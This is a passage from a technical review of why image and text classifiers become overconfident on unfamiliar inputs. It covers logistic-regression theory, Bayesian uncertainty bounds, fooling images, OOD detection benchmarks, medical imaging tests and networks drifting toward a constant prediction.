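All this assumes that the training set is separable. If the classes overlap and the classifier can't classify every example correctly, large weights increase the loss on the examples it gets wrong, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights. A small sample from overlapping classes can still happen to be separable, particularly when each example has many features.

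Candès and Sur (2018) worked out where the change happens for logistic regression, the linear classifier above, with Gaussian features (*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*). When the number of features $p$ and the number of examples $n$ are both large, the outcome depends on whether $p/n$ is above a critical value. If it is, the data are almost certainly separable and no finite best weights exist. Below the critical value, finite best weights almost certainly exist. The critical value is one half when the labels are random and both classes are equally likely. With 100 features, 150 randomly labeled examples are therefore very likely to be separable, and 1,000 are very unlikely to be. The critical value is lower when the features predict the label, because the classes then overlap less.

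Even below the critical value, the fitted weights are too large. With many features, the classifier can fit some of the noise in the labels, so the classes look further apart than they are. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features and found weights about 1.5 times their true size. With half as many features per example, the factor was 1.17, and it approaches 1 as $p/n$ approaches zero. An input with a true logit of 2 should have a confidence of 0.88. Inflation alone would raise this to 0.95 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. The weights also have random error.

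This differs from the textbook view that logistic regression is roughly unbiased once there are five or ten examples per feature. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about calibration in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. When the logistic model is exactly right, there are many more examples ($n$) than features ($p$), and the model is fitted without regularization, it is overconfident at every level of confidence. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to $p/n$, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves it. The direction of the error depends on the shape of the sigmoid, and they constructed a different curve for which the model is sometimes underconfident.

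Bai and colleagues studied inputs from the same source as the training data, but the inflated weights also scale up the logits of unfamiliar inputs. A larger training set should therefore lower confidence on many of those inputs too.

It's unclear how much of this applies to deep networks, which often have enough parameters to fit every training label however many examples there are. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed a linear version of this case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Their labels are noisy, but the features always outnumber the examples, so the training set is separable at every sample size even though the classes overlap. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the expected loss on new data is infinite and the calibration error doesn't vanish, but if it stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities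 approach the true ones as $n$ grows.

The right time to stop training depends on $n$ and on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the guarantee applies to an ideally tuned procedure. The result suggests that a larger sample makes such a model less overconfident only if something such as early stopping or a penalty on large weights keeps the weights finite.

### How confident the correct model is

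Correcting inflated weights doesn't necessarily make a classifier uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two equally common classes each have a single feature with a normal distribution of variance 1. Class −1 has its mean at −1 and class +1 has its mean at 1. By Bayes' rule, the logit of class +1 is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at $x$:

$$\frac{(x+1)^2}{2} - \frac{(x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

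The correct slope is 2. About 16% of each class falls on the wrong side of zero, so no classifier can be perfect. But in a sample of ten examples, there is an 18% chance that all ten fall on the correct side. If they do, the slope of a classifier that fits only a slope will grow for as long as training continues. With 100 examples, the chance is about three in 100 million, and the fitted slope will be close to 2.

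At $x = 5$, the correct slope gives a logit of 10 and a confidence of 0.99995, while a slope of 10 gives a confidence even closer to 1. More data have barely changed the confidence there, but they have made the classifier much less confident near the boundary. At $x = 0.5$, for example, a slope of 10 gives a confidence of 0.993, while the correct slope gives 0.73. A large sample corrects the slope, but the confidence at $x = 5$ comes mostly from the assumption that the logit continues in a straight line.

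### Why Bayesian models become more certain on average

A single fitted slope leaves out uncertainty about the slope. A Bayesian model includes it by averaging predictions over the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data.

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that epistemic uncertainty, in the sense of mutual information between label and weights, does not increase on average when the model receives more data. Let $Y$ be the unknown label of a test input $x$, let $\Theta$ be the weights, and let $Y'$ be the label of one new training example. Everything below is conditional on the existing training data and on both inputs. The information that $\Theta$ and $Y'$ together give about $Y$ can be split up in two ways:

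$$I(Y;\Theta) + I(Y;Y' \mid \Theta) = I(Y;Y') + I(Y;\Theta \mid Y')$$

Once the weights are known, the two labels are independent, so $I(Y;Y' \mid \Theta)$ is zero. Rearranging gives

$$I(Y;\Theta) - I(Y;\Theta \mid Y') = I(Y;Y') \geq 0$$

The left side is the expected drop in epistemic uncertainty at $x$, which can't be negative because mutual information is never negative. Repeating the step extends the result to any number of new examples.

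The proof does not require $x$ to resemble the training data, so the result also applies to OOD inputs. A Bayesian classifier of cats and dogs should, on average, become no more uncertain about an airplane as it sees more cats and dogs. The average drop in uncertainty from a new label is $I(Y;Y')$, the mutual information between that label and the model's answer for the airplane, which is zero if the two are independent.

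A new training example reduces epistemic uncertainty on average, but a surprising one can increase it. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to hypothesis A, under which an unfamiliar image is certainly a cat, and 0.1 to hypothesis B, under which it is certainly a dog. The epistemic uncertainty about the image is 0.33 nats. The model is then trained on an example whose label has probability 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B. The two hypotheses become equally probable, and the uncertainty rises to 0.69 nats. The probability of seeing this label was only 0.18. If the label had been different, the probability of B would have fallen to about 0.01 and the uncertainty to 0.07 nats. The average uncertainty over both outcomes is 0.18 nats, which is below the original 0.33.

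A similar argument applies to confidence. An exact Bayesian model's current prediction for an input equals the average of its future predictions over the possible new labels, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. In the example, the probability of "cat" becomes 0.5 or 0.988, and the weighted average is still 0.9. Confidence is the largest class probability, and the average of the largest probabilities can't be smaller than the largest average probability. The model's expected confidence therefore never falls at any input, and it rises if new data could change which class is most probable.

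These are averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. If the model's assumptions are wrong, labels it rates as unlikely may occur more often than it predicts, and its uncertainty may rise. The proof also requires the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a deep network. Fellaji and colleagues found that common approximations don't always follow the rule.

### Uncertainty that familiar data cannot remove

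The theorem rules out an expected increase but doesn't guarantee a decrease. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple example with no decrease. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and every training input is 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. At input 1 the label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect on the labels at input 0. Even a million training examples give no information about the hidden bit, so the epistemic uncertainty at input 1 stays at its maximum of 0.69 nats, though a single example at input 1 would reduce it to zero.

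If the training source occasionally produces the unfamiliar input, this account predicts that the uncertainty will disappear once the training set is large enough to include some examples of it. Suppose the unfamiliar input is a 1, and one training input in 1,000 is a 1. After 100 examples the expected uncertainty is still 90% of its starting value, after 1,000 it is 37%, and after 10,000 it is practically zero.

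Young also describes cases where familiar data increase epistemic uncertainty on average, which seems to contradict Fellaji and colleagues. In one of them, a hidden bit and a target bit are independent, and an observation reveals only whether they are equal. Before the observation, knowing the hidden bit would not help predict the target. Afterwards, it would determine the target, so the mutual information between them rises from 0 to 0.69. The proof above doesn't apply, because the observation depends on the target even when the hidden bit is known. That dependence is absent in Fellaji and colleagues' setting, where $\Theta$ includes everything that links one label to another.

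Training on cats and dogs therefore reduces a model's uncertainty about airplanes only if its answers for all three depend on shared weights. If the same few weights determine all three answers, learning about cats and dogs also determines the answer for airplanes. Any separate weights for airplanes stay as uncertain as they were before training.

### The confidence limit far from the data

ReLU networks with a distribution over their weights usually connect familiar and far-away inputs strongly, since the same linear function extends across a whole outer region. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* gives a formula for what happens there. In its simplest version there are two classes, and only the last layer's weights are uncertain. They have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If $\phi$ is the vector of features entering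 the last layer, a standard approximation (the probit approximation) gives a confidence of $\sigma(|z|)$ with

$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}$$

The numerator is the average logit, and $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$ is the logit's variance. A larger variance moves $z$ closer to zero and the confidence closer to one half.

Far out along a ray, the logit's mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so $z$ settles at a finite value. The numerator is at most $\|\mu\|\,\|\phi\|$, and the variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\,\|\phi\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the variance of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain. This gives the bound for an input $x$ scaled by $\delta$:

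$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \sigma(|z(\delta x)|) \;\leq\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

The number of training examples isn't in the formula, but it affects $\Sigma$. The paper obtains $\Sigma$ from the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior around the trained weights. For a logistic last layer with prior variance $\sigma_0^2$,

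$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\,\mathbf{I} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$. Each example adds a term, so the variance tends to fall roughly as $1/n$ in directions where the features vary. As $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ approaches zero, the bound approaches 1.

A model with a single weight illustrates the size of the effect. Assume that the weight's posterior mean stays at 0.5 and its posterior variance is $1/(1+n)$. These values don't come from a trained network.

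| Training examples | Variance of the weight | Confidence at $x = 10$ | Limiting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.986 | 0.9997 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.993 | 1 |

With 99 examples, the Bayesian model is nearly as confident far from the data as an ordinary one, because at a great distance only the weight's sign, not its size, determines the class. The exact limiting confidence is the posterior probability that the weight is positive, which is 0.94 with nine examples and 0.9999997 with 99. The approximation in the table somewhat underestimates this confidence.

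A real network's confidence may change less dramatically. An example with $p_i = 0.5$ contributes 0.25 times $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ to $\Sigma^{-1}$, but one with $p_i = 0.99$ contributes only about 0.01 times $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$. If the network is very confident on its training data, additional examples reduce the variance slowly. In directions where the features never vary, the variance stays at its prior value, as in Young's example. The network could therefore remain uncertain about an unfamiliar image that activates features the training images did not, however large the training set. The bound does not reflect this because it uses the least uncertain direction, so it can rise towards 1 while the confidence on that image stays the same.

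Confidence also depends on the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$. A larger value broadens the posterior and lowers confidence on familiar inputs as well as distant ones. The paper's value is chosen to keep confidence high on held-out images and low on random noise. Retuning it for each training set size could offset part of the effect of $n$, but the offset is limited because the examples dominate $\Sigma^{-1}$ once the prior is broad. Li and colleagues found that OOD detection with a last-layer Laplace approximation got worse with more training data and approached that of a model with fixed weights, much as the formula suggests.

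Members of an ensemble can also come to disagree less in a related way. When gradient descent trains a linear model, it changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, and the remaining components keep their random starting values. If several such models fit all the training examples exactly, their predictions on a new input can differ only because of the part of the input that lies outside that span. Young shows that the size of this disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights, which the experimenter chooses. Adding training examples can only widen the span, so in this linear case it can only reduce the disagreement.

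### When rising confidence is justified

In the example with two normal distributions, near-certainty at $x = 5$ is correct if the input must come from one of the two classes, because class +1 produces values near 5 about 22,000 times as often as class −1 does. A Bayesian who starts out unsure of the slope correctly becomes more confident in both the slope and the label at $x = 5$ as examples arrive.

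Now let class −1 have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The correct logit is no longer a straight line. Class +1 is more probable only between about −0.24 and 3.57. Outside that range class −1 is more probable because it is more spread out, and at $x = 5$ its probability is 0.94. A linear classifier can't represent this. Its logit still rises with $x$ because class +1 has the higher mean, so its confidence in class +1 tends to 1 as $x$ increases. Fewer than one training example in 100 lies beyond 3.57, so the examples that contradict the line have little influence on it. A larger sample determines the slope of the best line more precisely, which makes a Bayesian version of the model more certain of the wrong class at large $x$.

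A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights gives the true probabilities. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that more data generally do not fix a wrong model, although they do reduce the influence of a badly chosen prior. The posterior still narrows as data accumulate, around what *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) calls the "least bad" parameter. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) fits a straight line to data from a sine curve. As the number of data points rose from 15 to 50 to 250, the posterior concentrated more and more tightly on an incorrect line.

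More flexible models have a different problem. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) notes that overly restrictive models can be confidently wrong, whereas in a flexible class such as neural networks, several different functions may fit the training data perfectly. Functions that agree on every cat and dog can disagree about an airplane, and examples of cats and dogs can't determine which is right. A model's confidence about the airplane therefore depends on its prior or its training procedure. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), for instance, a Gaussian process, a flexible Bayesian model whose predictions depend on similarity to the training points, was highly uncertain on OOD inputs, though less so with more data, while ReLU networks had little or no uncertainty at any sample size.

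A model can also be exactly right about its training classes and still be wrong about an unfamiliar input. In the example of two classes with equal variance, a third kind of object, absent from the training data, might have values close to 5. The correct two-class model gives each of these objects a probability of about 0.99995 of belonging to class +1. With more examples of the two known classes, the fitted slope converges to 2, so the model remains confident about the unfamiliar objects.

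## Measurements of trained networks on unfamiliar images

Theory does not determine how confident a trained network will be on a given unfamiliar image, so researchers have measured it. Some search for images that make a network as confident as possible, and these searches can find images that it classifies with near-certainty. Others run the network on an existing collection of images that belong to none of its classes. Its average confidence on these collections is usually lower than on familiar images, but still far higher than it should be.

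### Fooling images

A fooling image is one that people can't recognise but that a network assigns to a class with near-certainty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a new one whenever the network scores it higher for some class than any earlier image. They used it on LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST digits, and AlexNet, a larger one trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet.

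In one version of the search, every pixel could change independently, so the images looked like television static. In the other, a small function computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

In every run, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, an image of static that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence after 20,000 generations was 21.59%, although the search had found an image with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. With patterned images, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

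Many of the patterns contain some feature of the predicted class. The one AlexNet labelled as a baseball has red stitching on a white background, and the one it labelled as a remote control has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues found that erasing some copies of a repeated element often lowered confidence slightly. Training on ordinary images does not penalize a network for high confidence when there is stitching but no ball.

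Some fooling images depend on peculiarities of a single network. Nguyen and colleagues took two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested each on images evolved against the other. The copy being tested chose the same class as the other copy for 64% of the images, but both were more than 99% confident in that class for only 6%. For LeNet, the figures were 46% and 27%.

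Retraining AlexNet with an extra class for images evolved to fool it lowered its median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. For LeNet, the evolutionary search still found images classified with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of the same kind of retraining.

### The maximum-softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel ran networks on existing datasets and random noise, rather than searching for difficult images, and used the largest softmax probability as a detection score. Salehi and colleagues credit them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and wrote in 2021 that this simple score was still not easy to beat.

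A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes and 77% on Gaussian noise. Its confidence was usually higher on CIFAR-10 test images, so confidence still separated them from the scenes with an AUROC of 95% and from the noise with an AUROC of 97%. Its mean confidence on the test images it misclassified was 80%, higher than on the scenes.

A network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 86% on handwritten characters from other alphabets, 92% on printed letters and 91% on Gaussian noise. When confidence was used to distinguish these images from MNIST digits, the AUROC was 96%, 85% and 90%, respectively.

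### Average confidence and the results of a search

Fooling images are exceptional cases found by search, so they don't contradict these averages over typical images. Hein and colleagues measured confidence on both kinds of image using the same networks. They trained LeNet on MNIST and a residual network on each of three other datasets, then computed mean maximum confidence (MMC) on several kinds of image. They trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and by itself reduces overconfidence.

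The noise images were either random pixels or training images with the pixels shuffled, blurred and then rescaled to restore contrast. The search started from such noise and adjusted the pixels over 200 steps to raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images, lowest and highest average | Noise | Noise after search |
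|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.991 | 0.492 (greyscale CIFAR-10) to 0.821 (handwritten letters) | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.980 | 0.722 (classrooms) to 0.732 (CIFAR-10) | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 (classrooms) to 0.800 (house numbers) | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531 (part of ImageNet) to 0.592 (classrooms) | 0.614 | 1.000 |

All four networks were less confident on unfamiliar images and plain noise than on familiar images, but the search made all four nearly certain. For the MNIST network, AUROC fell from 0.998 on plain noise to 0.031 after the search, so the altered noise received higher confidence than a real digit in about 97% of pairs. The search can move each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels in whichever direction raises confidence, and random sampling would practically never produce the same combination.

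Because the CIFAR-100 network has 100 classes, its MMC of 0.570 on house numbers gives an OCE of 0.56, even though it looks the least overconfident of the networks. The MNIST network's OCE on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs is lower, at 0.39.

Confidence didn't consistently fall as images became less like the training data. The MNIST network was less confident on noise than on letters, but the CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise (0.825) than on CIFAR-100 photographs (0.764), which look much more like its training images.

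Networks can also give near-certain predictions on images that were not designed to produce them. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, by Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, studied whether an attacker can use a network's confidence to identify its training images. A residual network trained on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images had a confidence that rounded to 1.0000 on a house number, a CIFAR-100 photograph and an image of random noise. The researchers chose these examples because they had misled the attack, so they don't show how often such confidence occurs.

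Average confidence can conceal differences between images. Hintersdorf and colleagues showed pictures of cats to a network trained to recognise dog breeds and separated the pictures by the entropy of the network's output. Mean confidence was 0.997 in the low-entropy group and 0.72 in the rest.

### Unseen breeds, ages and species

All these tests used images with no correct label among the network's classes. Other unfamiliar images do have a correct label, such as "cat" for a cat of an unfamiliar breed. For images of this kind, Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, counted how often a network was wrong when its confidence was at least 99%. In a well-calibrated classifier, fewer than 1% of such predictions are wrong.

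A residual network was pretrained on photographs of places and then fine-tuned separately for four tasks, with some kinds of examples within each class withheld from training. In the face task, the network trained only on people aged 18 to 59. In the cat and dog task, it trained on 9 cat breeds and 20 dog breeds, leaving three cat breeds and five dog breeds for the unfamiliar test.

| Task | Unfamiliar test images | Error rate at 99% confidence or more, familiar images | Same, unfamiliar images |
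|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | people under 18 or over 59 | 0.47% | 6.02% |
| Cat or dog | unseen breeds | 0.39% | 5.25% |
| Mammal, bird, fish, or reptile or amphibian | unseen kinds of animal | 1.34% | 8.70% |
| Which of 20 objects are present | a separately collected dataset | 0.22% | 0.55% |

In the face task, confident predictions were wrong about 13 times as often for unfamiliar ages as for familiar ones. The overall error rate rose about fivefold, from 2.8% to 14.7%. Errors therefore increased disproportionately among the network's most confident predictions, which a user would be least likely to check.

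The rise was much smaller on the object task. Both of its datasets were collected from the photo-sharing site Flickr by similar methods, so the second was only mildly unfamiliar. A different architecture gave almost the same result on faces, with error rates of 0.63% and 6.58%.

Li and Hoiem show two cats that the network labelled as dogs and a dog that it labelled as a cat, each with a confidence that rounds to 100.0%. Even so, roughly 91% to 95% of the 99%-confident predictions in the first three tasks were correct on unfamiliar images. Some of what the networks learned carried over to new breeds and ages, but their confidence was higher than their accuracy.

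### Recent image models

Some newer networks are underconfident on familiar images. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent architectures (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones (ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer). ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.77.

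Networks of six architectures were then tested on ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, and on two separate collections of photographs. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in all six. The older architectures became extremely overconfident as the images got harder. The recent ones started out underconfident, so this rise, which was smaller for them, often improved their calibration. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes, expected calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older architectures and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent ones. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts.

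Temperature scaling easily removes this underconfidence. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. For an underconfident network, the method divides the logits by a number below 1, which raises confidence on every input, including unfamiliar ones. On the most heavily corrupted images, the same correction increased EVA's ECE by 0.034.

Hekler and colleagues used only images of known classes, so their results don't show how confident the recent architectures are when no label is right. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested related models on images with no right label. Their benchmark comes from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. A relabelling project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images without any of the 1,000 labels. Annotators examined each one and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison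 barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers on the 655 images, using the largest softmax probability as the detection score. FPR@95 was between 70.5% and 85.8%, and AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76. The classifiers ranged from a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet, to DINOv3, with 6.7 billion parameters and pretraining on about 1.7 billion images. The ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.718, and DINOv3 had an AUROC of 0.753.

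More elaborate detection scores helped somewhat. The best of 21 scores let through 5 to 16 percentage points fewer of the unfamiliar images than softmax did, depending on the classifier. But every combination of classifier and score still let through at least 64.4% of them.

Detection based on softmax confidence missed at least 70% of the unfamiliar images for each of the eight classifiers, which included members of the ConvNeXt and EVA families. These figures measure detection, not whether average confidence on the 655 images was high or low.

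The benchmark is also unusually hard by design, because people had already mistakenly accepted each of its images as an example of an ImageNet class. ImageNet's training images went through the same labelling process, so they probably include similar mistakes. A network that labels a Denison barb as an electric ray may be partly reproducing errors in its training labels.

### Medical images and deployed systems

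Unfamiliar inputs are a practical problem in medicine because a classifier trained on a few diagnoses will be used on patients with other conditions. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports a test of a classifier trained to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from naevi, or ordinary moles. The researchers gave it images of two other skin conditions, actinic keratosis and seborrhoeic keratosis. The classifier was less confident on these than on naevi, but about as confident as on melanomas.

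A clinic that rejected low-confidence images to filter out the keratoses would therefore also reject a similar share of the melanomas, which it most needs to find. The researchers also tried models trained with the option of declining to answer, but these declined no more often on keratoses than on melanomas.

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* tests a more extreme mismatch. It takes networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and runs them on 49,101 ImageNet photographs, none of which shows a retina. The paper cautions that a classifier's uncertainty is not necessarily suited to detecting inputs far from the training data. The regions where a classifier is uncertain depend on its task and don't surround the training data evenly, so an input can be far from every retinal photograph and still fall where the classifier is confident.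 Hein and colleagues cite this work as a case of high confidence far from the training data.

There is less evidence from systems in everyday use. Li and Hoiem mention a photo service that tagged two Black people as gorillas, and a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck's trailer. They attribute both failures at least partly to poor confidence estimates on novel data, but give no confidence values for either system. The failures are well documented, but overconfidence is only a plausible contributing cause.

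### How the choice of OOD images changes the result

The same network can look reliable or unreliable depending on the images used to test it. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran their EVA classifier on 14 other OOD datasets and used whichever of the 21 scores worked best on each. The classifier wrongly accepted as in-distribution 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of a set its creators had checked by hand, and 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k.

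*ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research and reports similar results. A small ConvNeXt without ImageNet pretraining, combined with one of the more elaborate scores, accepted 84% of near-OOD images and 87% of far-OOD images as in-distribution, but only 7% of those labelled "extreme".

Some of the differences come from mistakes in the test sets. If an OOD set contains images of known classes, a network that confidently and correctly labels them appears to have failed. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 popular sets with hand-cleaned samples of them. With the cleaned samples, FPR@95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2% on average, and from 40.2% to 15.1% for a set of animal and plant species.

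Other test sets, such as ImageNet-O, are difficult by design. ImageNet-O contains only images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. Average confidence on ImageNet-O is therefore a poor guide to how often networks are overconfident on images that were not selected for causing overconfidence, especially for networks similar to that ResNet-50.

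### Why comparing finished networks does not isolate training set size

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set, MNIST, has only 60,000 images. AlexNet was trained on the larger ImageNet dataset and was harder to fool with static, which seemed to support their explanation. But ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes as MNIST and much larger images, and the two networks have different architectures, so training set size may not explain the difference.

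"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" reports that AlexNet gave fooling patterns the lowest confidence for breeds of cat and dog, which make up an unusually large share of ImageNet. The paper suggests two explanations. AlexNet may have overfitted cats and dogs less because it had seen more images of them, or similar breeds may have competed for probability. If a pattern looks equally like five breeds of spaniel, softmax can't give any of them more than 0.2, however many training images there are.

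Confidence can also vary widely when the training set stays the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network had a mean confidence of 87% on black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, while Hein and colleagues' had 49%. Both were trained on the same digits, but the first was a fully connected network trained for 30 epochs, and the second was a convolutional network trained for 100 epochs with weight decay. When networks also differ in training set size, readers could easily mistake the effects of such differences in architecture and training for an effect of the data.

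Networks trained on the same number of images can still differ in their confidence on unfamiliar ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, but Hein and colleagues' residual networks had a mean maximum confidence (MMC) of 0.80 on images of house numbers after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 after training on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images per class, so either difference could be responsible.

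Testing more networks doesn't isolate the effect of training set size unless some of them differ only in the number of training images. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) compares 42 trained ImageNet models on five OOD datasets. They include two versions of ConvNeXt-B, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes. Even these two differ in the variety of images and the amount of training, as well as in the number of images.

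## Experiments that move inputs gradually away from the training data

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on inputs that differed from the training data by varying amounts. This shows how predictions change as inputs become steadily less familiar, which average confidence on a few fixed collections of images does not. Predictions usually drifted towards a constant close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input, whereas the ReLU theorem might lead one to expect rising confidence.

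### The best guess without seeing the input

Kang and colleagues call this guess the optimal constant solution (OCS). It is the output $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training labels $y_i$, if the model has to give the same output for every input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

With cross-entropy loss, the constant probabilities that minimize the average loss are the class frequencies in the training data. For ten equally common classes, these are 0.1 each, with an average loss of 2.30. For two classes, one of which makes up nine tenths of the data, they are 0.9 and 0.1, with an average loss of 0.33. An even split between those two classes would give a loss of 0.69. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would give 0.47, because the loss is so high on the one example in ten from the rare class.

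A network that reached the OCS would have an OCE of zero, but it could still be confident. If 90% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, a classifier at the OCS would label every unfamiliar scan as healthy with a confidence of 0.9.

### How predictions changed with distance

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted inputs for the same tasks.

| Training data | Shifted inputs | Network |
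|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | images with synthetic corruptions | ResNet20 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | sketches and artistic renditions | ResNet50 |
| Product images of furniture | photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| 17 classes of living things | different subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| 26 classes of objects | different subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users | DistilBERT, a text transformer |
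| Skin images | patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| Faces labelled with age | blurred faces | a VGG-style network |

The OOD score measures how unfamiliar a test set is. It is the average probability that a simple classifier, trained to tell the test inputs from the training inputs, assigns to the right answer on the test set. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

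For the classifiers, the distance between a prediction and the OCS was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With ten equally common classes, and the remaining probability split equally among the other nine, a prediction with a confidence of 0.99 is 2.22 from the OCS and one with a confidence of 0.80 is 1.36 away.

Predictions tended to be closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS) on test sets with higher OOD scores. The trend was fairly consistent across images and text, and across classification and regression. Some of the regression networks also predicted a standard deviation, which grew as the inputs became less familiar in Kang and colleagues' examples with digits and CIFAR-10 images. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that unfamiliar inputs simply make all of a network's outputs smaller.

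Despite this trend, the networks may still have been overconfident. When a prediction's distance from the OCS falls from 2.22 to 1.36, a drop of almost 40%, its confidence is still 0.80, the average that Hein and colleagues measured for a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers. Overconfidence can even grow while confidence falls, if accuracy falls faster. Hekler and colleagues' finding that confidence rose relative to accuracy on corrupted photographs is therefore compatible with a drift towards the OCS.

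Kang and colleagues changed the style, source or quality of the inputs but kept the task the same, so all of these test inputs also had a correct answer. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about inputs that belong to no trained class. For the Amazon reviews, they made the shift larger by keeping only misclassified reviews. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this selection alone could bring predictions closer to the OCS.

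The drift toward a constant prediction is useful when that constant leads to a safe answer. In a task designed by Kang and colleagues, a correct label earned a reward of 1, a wrong label earned −4, and declining to answer earned 0. With ten equally common classes, the best constant estimate of the reward for naming each class is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, which is worse than declining. Networks trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the shift grew. Ordinary classifiers almost never declined, because declining is never the correct label in their training data.

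### Why the input matters less

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the signal from unfamiliar inputs weakening from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies its incoming features $\phi(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds biases $b$ and applies a nonlinearity. The features of training inputs lie mostly in the few directions that $W$ amplifies most. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie less in those directions, so $W\phi(x)$ is shorter and the next layer receives a weaker signal. The biases are the same for every input, so once the signal is weak enough, they determine most of the output.

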